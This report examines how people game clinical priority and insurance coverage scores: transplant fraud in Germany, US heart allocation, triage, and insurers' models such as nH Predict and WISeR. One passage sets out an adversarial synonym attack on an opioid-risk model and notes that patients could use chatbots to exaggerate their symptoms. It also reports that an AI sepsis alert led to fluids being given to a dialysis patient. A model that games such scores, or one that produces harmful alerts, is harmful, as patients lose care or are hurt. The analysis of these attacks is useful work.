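The German Medical Association then had its auditors visit every transplant centre. *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Verrel, 2020) summarises the results for 61 liver, heart and lung programmes and 2,153 transplants, mostly from before the scandal. The auditors compared a sample of each programme's cases with the original charts. They judged that there were systematic breaches in 23% of the programmes and almost 19% of the cases, or about 400 transplants. They had found no such problems in kidney and pancreas programmes.

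The methods depended on what each organ's rules rewarded:

- For livers, hospitals reported dialysis that had not happened or misreported the number and size of tumours.
- For hearts, they gave false doses and durations for drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, because long treatment at a high dose counted as a sign of urgency.
- For lungs, some took patients off oxygen before a blood test or made them exert themselves. Others tested blood from a vein, which carries less oxygen than blood from an artery.

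One heart centre argued that it gave the drugs in intervals because continuous treatment was out of date, but the intervals exactly matched the deadlines for renewing a patient's urgent status. At other centres, auditors found blacked-out entries and intensive-care charts that differed from the copies sent to Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in Germany and seven other countries. These are much clearer signs of intent than an unusual test result.

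However, the 19% covers more than falsified records. Many of the complaints about liver programmes concerned patients who had been put on the list without first abstaining from alcohol for six months, a rule that the BGH later rejected in its strict form. Some limits appeared only in Eurotransplant's manual, not in the official guidelines, and the auditors sometimes judged similar cases differently. Verrel took part in many of the audits and chaired the commission responsible for the guidelines, so he is well informed but not neutral. He reports no evidence that hospitals favoured privately insured patients.

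### Why the surgeon went free

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in 11 cases and with causing bodily harm resulting in death in three others. The trial court acquitted him in 2015. Prosecutors appealed on eight of the attempted manslaughter charges, and the BGH upheld the acquittal in June 2017.

In six of the eight cases, the courts found that the defendant had arranged for Eurotransplant to receive false reports of dialysis. All eight patients were dangerously ill. The trial court found no sign that patients had bribed him, and it didn't find that he had acted mainly to improve his reputation. However, Rehsmann says the Göttingen case involved financial incentives linked to the number of transplants.

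His intent towards the patients he had pushed down the list was hard to establish. To convict him, the court needed to find that he had accepted the death of a patient who would almost certainly have lived longer with the liver. He said he had trusted that the first person he overtook would soon get another offer, because patients with high scores received more offers than they could use. The trial court believed him, and some evidence supported his account. Between October 2008 and October 2011, almost 35% of German livers went through a faster procedure that began after hospitals had refused an organ several times. But hospitals often refuse livers of poor quality, so a later offer might not have been as good. The trial court also held that he could not have foreseen what would happen to patients further down the list.

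In the other two cases, the surgeon was found to have broken the rules by listing patients who had not completed the required six months without alcohol. The BGH held that this could not be a crime against the patients they overtook, because the law gave no clear basis for punishing it and medical evidence did not justify excluding every patient who had not completed the six months.

The acquittal therefore doesn't mean that the reports were true or that nobody was harmed. After the judgment, the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2017) pointed out that Germany had made it a crime in 2013 to falsify a patient's health data to gain priority, with up to two years in prison. Prosecutors no longer have to show what happened to anyone else on the list. Even so, Verrel found that the audits had led to hardly any criminal penalties by 2020.

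Later audits found far fewer breaches, and the latest report Verrel discusses found no systematic ones for transplants from 2016 to 2018. Verrel credits the audits, which probably did deter false reports. But the Medical Association also rewrote some disputed rules, which would have reduced the count even if some doctors had not changed their behaviour.

### Did the scandal reduce organ donation?

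Gaming could also cause deaths if it made people less willing to donate organs. In January 2013 Germany's organ donation foundation said the scandal had "massively shaken" public faith in the system (Associated Press, *Organ donations fall in Germany after scandal*, 2013). *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors*, a study of seven university hospitals, attributes a marked drop in donations in 2012 to the scandal and notes that donations never recovered.

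But donations had been falling since 2010, two years before the news broke. Schulte, Borzikowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Decline in Organ Donation in Germany*, examined all 112 million German hospital stays from 2010 to 2015. *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* reports that potential donors rose by 13.9% over that period while donations fell by 32.3%, and concludes that hospitals were failing to identify many potential donors. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* adds that public support for donation stayed high and the number of people with donor cards almost doubled over the decade.

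The scandal may still have had an effect, by discouraging hospital staff instead of the public. In *Retrieving Organs, Losing Motivation?*, Mähr, Sangrigoli and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in Italy by comparing regions with more and less media coverage of two corruption cases. News about a corrupt surgeon reduced the number of potential donors that intensive-care staff reported, but news about a corrupt hospital manager did not. The German scandal may well have made an existing decline worse, but nobody has established by how much.

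### Hearts and balloon pumps

The United States still ranks patients waiting for a heart transplant partly by how their doctors treat them. The old system had three levels of urgency, and too many patients with very different risks had reached the top one. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* describes how the national transplant network replaced that system with six levels in October 2018, partly to separate these patients by risk. A patient can qualify for status 2, the second most urgent, if doctors insert a balloon pump, a catheter in the aorta with a balloon that inflates and deflates to help the heart move blood.

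Before the change, doctors warned that hospitals might use the pump to raise a patient's status, since it is easier to insert than other devices. The network's ethics committee also warned in 2018 that a doctor could raise a patient's priority with more advanced treatment "even in the absence of true medical necessity" (Carmack and Messick, 2023, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements*).

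Use of the pump then rose steeply. Carmack and Messick report that patients with balloon pumps made up 13% of candidates before the change and 45% of additions to status 2 after it. Those figures exaggerate the increase, because the first covers the whole waiting list and the second covers only status 2. Hospitals had a strong reason to use such devices. *Use of mechanical circulatory support and survival* cites evidence that patients on temporary heart support now get transplants faster and at higher rates, while more stable patients with long-term implanted pumps get them at lower rates.

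Patients given pumps after the change also seem to have been less ill than those given them before. Before the change, patients with pumps died on the waiting list about as often as others who would qualify for status 2, which is why the network assigned them that status. Afterwards, their death rate was closer to that of status 3 patients, as one would expect if doctors had begun using pumps in healthier patients.

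Another clue comes from patients with restrictive or hypertrophic heart disease, in which the heart muscle is stiff or thickened, and from adults born with heart defects. Support devices seldom help these patients, so the network had created special exceptions for them. Yet *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients* found that they appeared to reach status 2 mainly through balloon pumps.

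In 2023 the network proposed that patients should first try drugs that strengthen the heartbeat, and get priority for having a balloon pump only if the drugs failed. It reviewed 2,206 registrations that had used the existing balloon-pump rule. Between 65% and 83%, depending on which forms the analysts used, lacked a sufficient record of such drugs and so would not have qualified under the proposal. Some of these patients may have tried the drugs anyway, since the old rule gave hospitals no reason to record it. The board approved the stricter rule in December 2023, according to OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023).

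### Strategic treatment or good care?

None of this identifies a particular patient whose pump was unnecessary. In Göttingen, an auditor could check the chart for dialysis and find that there had been none. A balloon pump, however, is physically present and does support the heart. Doctors may use the same kind of pump in two patients with the same blood pressure for quite different reasons, and the charts may not show the difference.

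A doctor may also have both reasons at once. Goswami, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Percutaneous Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support as a Bridge to Heart Transplantation*, say that their Mayo Clinic centre in Florida revised its use of devices after 2018 "to optimize support and shorten wait times". They used another type of pump only in selected patients for whom drugs had failed. A shorter wait is good for the patient who gets it, and a doctor who didn't consider the rules when choosing treatment might be serving that patient badly.

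The change in priorities probably helped some very sick people too. Deaths among the most urgent patients fell from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years under the new system, according to *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing*. So the national figures suggest that hospitals changed treatment in response to the rules, but we can't tell from them how many of the extra pumps were good care and how many were gaming.

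### Exceptions that take effect before review

Hospitals can also request an exception to give a patient a higher heart status, arguing that the patient is as sick as others who meet the standard criteria. The patient gets that status as soon as the hospital applies, and a regional board reviews the case later. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) covers 38,594 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and the end of 2023. Hospitals requested exceptions for 8,269 of them. The share of patients with a request ranged from none at some centres to all at others.

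Boards approved 96.9% of the applications, which usually reached them after three days. A quarter of the patients with requests, 2,087 people, already had a new heart before the board received the application. The board later refused 115 of these applications.

Of those 115 patients, 67 received their hearts while in status 2. Without the exception, 32 of them would have been in status 4 and 19 in status 6, the lowest active level. Together, the 115 patients moved ahead of other candidates 7,381 times, though at most 115 of those candidates could have received the hearts instead.

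A refusal doesn't prove gaming, because a doctor may honestly think a patient is sicker than the formula suggests and the board may disagree. When boards approve almost everything, approval doesn't show that a patient needed the exception. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that patients with exceptions die less often on the waiting list than those who meet the standard criteria, but *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* found this only in statuses 1 and 2. In statuses 3 and 4, patients with exceptions died more often, and the study concluded that exceptions put patients at roughly the right level. The timing of the checks is a clearer problem, because a hospital that wanted to exaggerate could succeed before anybody checked.

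### Ambulances, emergency desks and online triage

Triage decisions are far more common than transplants and much easier to influence. A caller who wants an ambulance sooner can say that the patient is struggling to breathe. The crew may discover the exaggeration, but only after the ambulance has arrived. Someone using an online symptom checker can keep changing an answer until it recommends an appointment. In the cost-benefit test, altering an answer takes no effort and the penalty is close to zero.

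That shows why people might do it, but not how many do. To measure that, researchers would need to know what callers would have said if their answers had made no difference, and dispatch records don't contain that information. Comparing calls with what crews found can't supply it either. If crews find that 600 of 1,000 top-priority patients were in no immediate danger, those 600 cases include any in which the caller lied, along with those in which the caller panicked or misunderstood a question, the patient recovered before the crew arrived, or the script was deliberately cautious. Interviews could reveal that some people adjust their answers and why, but a small group of volunteers could not establish how often it happens.

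Staff can also change the result. A triage nurse who thinks a score is too low may place the patient in a more urgent category. If the rules allow overrides and she records hers, this is ordinary clinical judgement. If she enters more pain than the patient reported, it is gaming, though it may also be a workaround of the kind Slee described. An unusually high share of urgent patients on one nurse's shift could reflect overrides, false entries or a night when more patients were seriously ill.

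Patients have more room to exaggerate when they describe symptoms to a language model in their own words than when they choose from a fixed list of answers. A patient could also ask one chatbot how to describe a symptom so that another will treat it as urgent. The laboratory attacks on medical chatbots involved hidden instructions and invented evidence, so they can't show how a triage model would respond to a patient who overstates real symptoms. To test this directly, researchers could take cases whose correct urgency doctors had agreed on, give the model an honest and an exaggerated account of each, and count how often its urgency rating changed. Nurses would need to assess the same accounts for comparison, since they might be just as easy to persuade.

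### Who gains from changing a hospital alert?

Patients on a ward have little reason to manipulate a sepsis or deterioration score, and few would know how. The people who enter the measurements have more reason to. A nurse worried about a patient may want a higher score to bring a doctor quickly, while a nurse on an understaffed night shift may want a lower score to avoid another call about a patient who seems stable.

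A small change in one recorded measurement can affect how urgently a patient is seen under NEWS, the early warning score used in British hospitals. A breathing rate of 20 a minute adds no points, but a rate of 21 adds 2. Recording 20 instead of 21 can therefore lower a patient's total from 5 to 3, which leads to a nurse's assessment instead of an urgent review. Someone who counts breaths for 15 seconds and multiplies by four can't record 21, so a reading of 20 may be an honest approximation. A score with unpublished weights, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, is harder to game in this way.

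Quality targets could give managers a motive too, depending on what they measure. Suppose a hospital has to treat patients within an hour of a sepsis alert. It can meet the target by treating them faster, but also by raising the alert threshold, so that alerts fire later and only for obvious cases. A target for the share of septic patients who trigger an alert would instead encourage a lower threshold, which would produce more false alarms for staff to handle.

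A target based on death rates could reward broader diagnosis. If 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die, its death rate is 20%. If it also labels 50 mildly ill patients as septic and one of them dies, the rate falls to 14% although nobody's care has improved. The hospital could do this without changing the alert score. In the United States, Medicare reports how often each hospital gives sepsis patients a set of tests and treatments on time. Medicare uses medical charts, not the hospital's alert software, to decide which patients to count, so a manager who wanted a better result would have more reason to influence what doctors write than to change the software's calculations.

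## Can the scores that decide coverage be gamed, and by which side?

Insurers also use models to help decide whether to pay for a treatment, a hospital stay or a prescription. Doctors and hospitals write the records used by these models, so a doctor who wants a different decision has to change the record. The insurer chooses the model, its threshold and how many cases a person reviews, so it can get a different decision without altering any records.

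### From request to payment

Under prior authorization, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor's office sends diagnosis codes, notes and test results. Staff or software compare these with the insurer's criteria, and the insurer approves the request, refuses it or asks for more information. After a refusal, the doctor can send more evidence, talk to a doctor who works for the insurer, or appeal. In claims review, the insurer makes a similar check when it receives the bill after treatment.

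Models can approve routine requests, predict how long a patient will need care, or flag bills that look fraudulent. Many insurers hire technology firms to make prior authorization decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans, according to the USC Schaeffer Center.

| Step | What the provider can change | What the insurer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Codes, wording, which results to attach | Which treatments need approval |
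| Score | Only the record that goes in | The model, its training data and its threshold |
| Human review | Extra evidence, a phone call | How many cases staff read, and their targets |
| Appeal | Whether to appeal, and how well | How much effort an appeal takes |

Private Medicare plans made nearly 50 million of these decisions in 2023 and refused 3.2 million requests, while traditional Medicare reviewed fewer than 400,000. Potter (2026) adds in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the private plans' refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Potter is a critic of the industry, but the figures come from published counts. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or can supply a missing document, so the success rate doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals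 were wrong.

### Doctors who bend the rules for patients

The best-known evidence of gaming by doctors is older than any of these models. Wynia and colleagues (2000), in *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients*, reported a 1998 postal survey of a random sample of American doctors, 720 of whom replied. In the previous year, 39% had "sometimes" or more often used at least one of three tactics to get a patient's care covered. Relias Media gives the figures for each:

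- 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was, for example to prevent an early discharge from hospital.
- 24% had changed the official diagnosis.
- 10% had recorded signs or symptoms that the patient did not have.

According to a news report of the time, *Doctors Say They Deceive Insurers to Help Patients*, 37% of the doctors said patients sometimes or more often asked them to deceive insurers, and 28.5% thought it necessary to "game" the system to provide good care. Of those who used the tactics, 54% were doing so more than before.

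The survey counted doctors rather than claims, so it can't show what share of requests contained something false. A doctor who exaggerates every week counts the same as one who does it a few times a year. The response rate was 64%, and the doctors who didn't respond may have had more to hide or may have been less annoyed with insurers. But few people have a reason to falsely admit to deceiving an insurer, so the practice was clearly common.

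A second analysis of the same survey, *Impact of Managed Care on Physicians' Decisions to Manipulate Reimbursement Rules*, looked for causes and found that doctors' ethical beliefs mattered, as did requests from patients, lack of time and the share of patients on Medicaid. Trouble with insurers' reviews also had an indirect effect. If that is right, an insurer that makes approval harder will receive more distorted records, and a model trained on those records will learn from the distortions too.

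Doctors sometimes learn what to write from the insurer's own process. In a separate survey by Medical Economics, a doctor described discussing a CT scan for 45 minutes before a clerk said that "headache" would get it approved. Among internists, 32% admitted to misleading insurers about diagnoses, compared with 10% of paediatricians.

### Wording a record to get an opioid approved

Finlayson and colleagues imagined a doctor doing the same to a machine. An insurer uses a model to refuse opioid prescriptions for patients with a high risk score. A doctor is certain that her patient badly needs OxyContin, a strong opioid, but expects a refusal, so she enters phrases or billing codes that an algorithm has selected to produce an approval.

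In their illustration, replacing "back pain" with "lumbago" and "chronic alcohol abuse" with "chronic alcohol dependence" in a patient's note changes the score from high to low. Nobody ran this test on an insurer's real model, although other researchers had shown that well-chosen synonyms can make software misclassify text.

Only one of the two substitutions clearly preserves the diagnosis. Lumbago is another name for lower back pain, so a model that treats the two terms differently has made a mistake. But American psychiatrists used to diagnose alcohol abuse and alcohol dependence as separate conditions, and dependence was usually more serious, so a doctor who swaps those terms may be changing the diagnosis.

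In the doctor's favour, she has examined the patient, while the model has only the record. An appeal may take days, and a patient who already takes opioids could go into withdrawal in that time. Wynia and colleagues, quoted by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), write that some doctors who manipulate the rules may see it as a covert form of patient advocacy, or even a professional duty.

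But insurers adopted these scores because doctors had prescribed too many opioids, and many of those doctors were probably just as certain that their patients needed them. A phrase that gets the drug for a patient who needs it will also get it for a patient it will harm. Any false codes the doctor enters stay in the chart, and a colleague may later treat the patient for a disease they don't have.

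Doctors seem to judge such cases by what is at stake. *Tips from Other Journals*, by Apgar, summarises a 1999 study by Freeman and colleagues in which doctors approved of deception more readily when a patient's life was in danger than in less serious cases, and least readily for cosmetic treatment. Freeman and colleagues worried about the long-term loss of integrity and recommended wider rights of appeal instead. An appeal would help the opioid patient only if it were fast. Choosing a true synonym is much easier to defend than inventing a code.

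### When an opioid score flags the wrong patient

The more often an opioid score is wrong, the more often a doctor would have good reason to override it. Serious harm from opioids is uncommon in any one year, so even a fairly accurate score will flag many people who would never have been harmed.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients with opioid prescriptions will misuse the drug or overdose within a year. A score that flags 80% of them and 10% of the other patients would flag 800 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so only about 7% of the flags would be right. Raising the threshold would reduce the wrong flags but miss more of the patients at risk.

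Some wrong flags come from the choice of inputs. NarxCare, a widely used American system, calculates scores from state databases of controlled drugs pharmacies have dispensed. Seeing several prescribers raises concern because some people collect opioids from many doctors, but a cancer patient with a surgeon, an oncologist and a pain specialist can produce a similar pattern. The patient can't fix the score by correcting the record, because the record is already accurate.

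A doctor who sees a warning can ask the patient about it, but when an insurer automatically refuses payment, the patient finds out at the pharmacy. The same rate of wrong flags therefore does more harm when the score controls payment directly.

### AI-written notes, requests and appeals

Software now writes some of the records that insurers' models use. An AI note-taker listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, and other tools suggest billing codes. In the United States, the fee for an ordinary office visit depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took. A busy doctor might discuss a patient's knee, diabetes and insomnia but write only about the knee. If the software includes all three, the note may support a higher fee.

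Suppose a clinic bills 1,000 visits, each at either $90 or $130. If the software raises the share billed at the higher fee from 40% to 50%, the clinic earns $4,000 more. The software could be adding problems that the doctor treated but used to leave out, or recording a passing remark about sleep as a problem that the doctor managed.

Billing data alone therefore can't show whether AI note-taking leads to upcoding. A better test would assign the software to doctors at random and have independent coders compare each note with a recording of the visit. If the clinic keeps the recordings, auditors would also have better evidence than they have for handwritten notes.

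Language models can also draft authorization requests and appeals. This matters most where a refusal costs the provider little. Under WISeR, a Medicare pilot that brings AI into prior authorization, doctors can resubmit a refused request as many times as they like, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the US Government Accountability Office. Suppose a weak request has a 30% chance of approval each time, independently of earlier attempts. After four attempts, the chance of at least one approval is 76%:

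1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer may remember the case and resubmitting does not supply a missing test result. But a clinic can learn from each refusal, much as a black-box attacker learns from a model's outputs, and software can produce each new version with almost no effort. Resubmission is still worth allowing, because many first requests are refused for missing paperwork that the doctor can easily supply.

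Making appeals easier could also help patients. If 88% of refusals by private Medicare plans go unchallenged, some patients are probably giving up on care they would get if they appealed. The extra appeals might succeed less often than today's, since people already contest many of the strongest cases.

### The length-of-stay tool

The most prominent lawsuit over an insurer's model concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient with records of about six million others to predict how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

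The families of former patients sued UnitedHealth Group in November 2023. The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admitted the injury, the refusal and the appeals, but denied wrongdoing.

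The complaint alleges that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many reports of the case repeat the first figure as the tool's "90% error rate". Of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 refusals on appeal, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the tool's overall accuracy from the 90% figure, though it is a good reason to examine more of the refusals.

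UnitedHealth's main defence is that the tool doesn't make the decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is "a guide" to what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

However, evidence about how staff used the tool suggests that they may have had little freedom to disagree with it, even if a person signed every refusal. The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Potter adds that the target was for 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target would be looser for any one patient if managers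 applied it to an average, but staff who kept extending stays would still risk discipline.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). This suggests that the tool increased refusals, but the new company could have done so in other ways. UnitedHealth also gave the court evidence that naviHealth does not use the tool for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. If the Senate's rate includes those hospitals, nH Predict can't explain all of the increase.

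The court has not decided who is right. It found that federal law overrides several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the contract claims depend on whether the company kept that promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement, and how managers rewarded staff. The company does not have to hand over the source code, rules or data.

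Under the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action for all affected patients, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

### Paying a contractor to find savings

The WISeR pilot started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers more than a dozen procedures that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and have the claim reviewed before payment. In both cases a private technology company does the review, and the contractor that normally pays Medicare's claims follows the company's decision.

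The regional contractors that ordinarily review claims are reimbursed for the cost of their work, while WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they prevent. CMS set some limits on this incentive. A clinician must make the final decision on every refusal, poor quality scores reduce a company's pay, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The appeal rule may be a weak deterrent. Suppose a refused procedure would have cost $5,000 and the company's share is 10%, or $500. If patients appealed 12% of refusals and won 80% of those appeals, as in private Medicare plans, the company would keep an average of $452 per refusal. Successful resubmissions and quality penalties would lower that figure, but the company could still refuse many necessary procedures before the appeal rule made those refusals unprofitable.

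The first study of the pilot, by Neprash and Barnett in the medical journal JAMA, compared the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, gives the changes in use:

| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the pilot | −22% | −4% |
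| Services that CMS planned to include but never did | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz estimates the fall relative to other states at about 15% for the injections and 20% for the other services in the pilot. A general decline in medical care in the pilot states should also have affected the services in the last row, but those did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not on Medicare and didn't need WISeR's approval, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger.

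The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* points out that the study doesn't show whether patients lost care they needed. The effect also faded in the second quarter. Many approvals were late in the first months, so the simpler explanation is that some patients may have had their procedures later. Doctors may instead have learned how to word their requests, honestly or otherwise.

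Letters from CMS, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued to obtain, show long delays. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, some for 23 days, when the limit was three days. CMS told Washington's contractor that its pattern of refusals raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

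*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes the foundation's earlier release of about 1,000 pages as evidence of widespread refusals and reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the later letters, which don't show what happened to individual patients or that any company refused requests in order to increase its pay. A missing letter could just as well result from a rushed launch, which is how the companies that replied explained it.

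A Senate attempt to repeal WISeR failed by 46 votes to 50 in July. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, but the temporary spending law that left it in place expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents in Congress could use the next spending law to stop it.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose an insurer pays for nursing care when its model estimates at least a 0.50 chance that the patient still needs it. One patient's estimate is 0.60. If someone tampers with her record and lowers the estimate to 0.45, the insurer stops paying. If the insurer instead raises the threshold to 0.65, it also stops paying, but her record is accurate and her estimate is still 0.60.

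Tampering with the inputs is an adversarial attack. Raising the threshold is neither an attack nor gaming, because nobody has changed the inputs, but the patient loses the same care in both cases.

Raising the threshold usually affects more people. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.65 and 150 of 1,000 patients have estimates in between, all 150 lose coverage at once. If their estimates average 0.58 and the model is accurate, about 87 of them still need the care. Neither a test for adversarial robustness nor an auditor comparing the records with the patients would find anything wrong. To notice the change, someone would need to know the old threshold or see a sudden rise in refusals.

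Insurers can have good reasons to move a threshold, since paying for unnecessary care raises everyone's premiums. A model can also be biased without anyone changing the threshold. If a length-of-stay tool is trained on patients whose insurers stopped paying early, it will predict short stays, and an insurer that follows the predictions will keep ending stays early.

### Laws on automated refusals

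Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances. A doctor or other suitable professional must review a refusal on medical grounds. In February 2024, CMS told plans that they may use an algorithm to help them decide, but may not end a nursing-home stay just because a model predicted it would be over by then. Lokken received his care in 2022, before the rule, which is one reason his family's case depends on the wording of the plan.

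Several states have their own laws on how insurers can refuse care. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas bars automated systems from making a refusal, even in part. These laws generally don't cover Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans, and they don't cover many large employers' health plans either.

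Most of these rules cover who makes the refusal, but not where an insurer should set its threshold or how long a reviewer has to spend on a case. *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) calls for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims. That transparency would make a change of threshold easier to notice.

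A lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at a rate of about one a second. If that is true, a doctor signed every refusal without having time to open any of the patients' files.

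## Who is harmed, and how would anyone know?

The best-measured harm from gaming is the financial harm to everyone who pays for Medicare. The most serious harm is the death of a patient who loses a bed or an organ to someone with an inflated score, but nobody has counted those deaths.

| Who | How gaming harms them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced patients | They lose a bed or an organ | Lost places measured for some organs; deaths inferred |
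| Patients with a false diagnosis | A later doctor or model relies on it | Doubtful diagnoses measured; injuries mostly hypothetical |
| Patients whose insurer gets stricter | They wait longer or go without care | Delays measured; the link to gaming inferred |
| Honest clinicians, hospitals and insurers | They earn less, look worse or face more checks | Measured for insurers; inferred for hospitals |
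| The public | Higher premiums and taxes | Estimated from payment data |
| Patients scored by a model that learned from gamed records | The model misjudges their risk | Hypothetical |
| Targets of a technical attack | Wrong diagnosis or treatment | Experiments only |

### The last bed

Suppose an intensive-care bed halves a patient's risk of death, and two patients need the last bed. Patient A's true risk of death is 40%. Patient B's is 10%, but someone has altered B's record so that the score shows 45%.

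| Who gets a bed | A's risk | B's risk | Deaths per 100 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 30 |
| B | 40% | 5% | 45 |
| Both | 20% | 5% | 25 |

Staff who trust the score give the bed to B. This raises B's chance of survival by 5 percentage points but lowers A's by 20, which means about 15 more deaths for every 100 such swaps.

If the ward has two free beds and admits both patients, B's false score displaces nobody, and 25 patients in 100 pairs die with or without it. If the ward had room for both four times out of five, every 100 false scores would lead to an average of 3 additional deaths instead of 15. A false entry that does no harm in a quiet week can therefore lead to a death during a winter flu outbreak, when beds are short.

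The result also depends on how ill B really is. If B's true risk is also 40%, the swap doesn't change the expected number of deaths, though A still loses a place the rules would have given to A. If B's true risk is 50% but the score misses something and shows 30%, a doctor who falsifies an entry to get B the bed prevents about 5 deaths per 100 swaps. This is the strongest case for the workarounds Slee described. But a doctor at B's bedside usually knows nothing about A, so she can't tell which case applies.

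Nobody can make the same calculation for the transplant cases in Germany and the United States. Records show who moved ahead of whom, but a patient who misses one liver may get another a week later. Investigators would have to estimate how long each displaced patient would have lived with the organ they missed.

A falsely high score can also harm the patient it belongs to by leading to treatment they don't need, even when there is no shortage. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown healthcare technology* page describes a report from a nurse in Nevada in February 2026. A sepsis alert, apparently from an AI system, had prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient, who may be unable to clear the extra fluid. A clinician stepped in. Nobody suggested that anyone had gamed the alert, but a deliberate false alarm could have the same effect.

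### A false diagnosis in the record

In 2024 the US health department's inspector general found that insurers had collected about $7.5 billion from questionable diagnoses they added for 1.7 million Medicare Advantage members, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medicare Advantage insurers boosted income in questionable ways* (2026). KFF's *Chart Reviews Increase Payments to Medicare Advantage Insurers* reports that a larger group, 62% of members, had at least one record from a review of their medical charts, and that these records added diagnoses far more often than they removed them.

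A questionable diagnosis may still be correct, but some look almost impossible. The Wall Street Journal found that insurers had added many diagnoses that contradicted patients' own doctors. In 66,000 cases, the patient had a diagnosis of diabetic cataracts despite already having had cataract surgery, according to RISE's *Medicare Advantage plans were paid billions for diseases patients never had*.

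A false diagnosis is more dangerous in a patient's medical record than in an insurer's submission to Medicare, because the next doctor may act on it. When an insurer adds a code after a chart review, it sends the code to Medicare, and the patient's doctor may never see it. In a case against Sutter Health, a California hospital group, the government cited a patient whose record listed thyroid cancer as a current condition five years after surgeons had removed the gland. This example comes from a news article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public insurance. No court has fully tested the allegation.

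False records can also defeat the audits that are supposed to catch false codes. The owner of a chain of foot clinics pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy to defraud the United States and to making false statements about health care. According to Truthout's *Insurance industry backed alternative to Medicare is stealing our tax dollars*, prosecutors had accused him of creating a record system that added codes for diseases patients didn't necessarily have, including vascular disease. A Minnesota insurer won an appeal against a Medicare audit after relying on the chain's diagnoses of vascular disease for 11 patients. Those 11 diagnoses may have been correct, but an auditor who checks codes against the chart can't tell whether the chart itself is false.

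All these accounts document doubtful entries much better than they document injuries. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Yet another whistleblower alleges Medicare Advantage fraud* (2016), a Florida doctor who sued Humana as a whistleblower alleged only that misleading diagnoses "could harm patients".

### When others exaggerate

Gaming by some doctors can harm other doctors' patients. An insurer that raises its threshold to offset exaggeration will refuse some patients whose doctors are honest, just as the higher triage threshold left an honest patient waiting. Those doctors then have a new reason to exaggerate.

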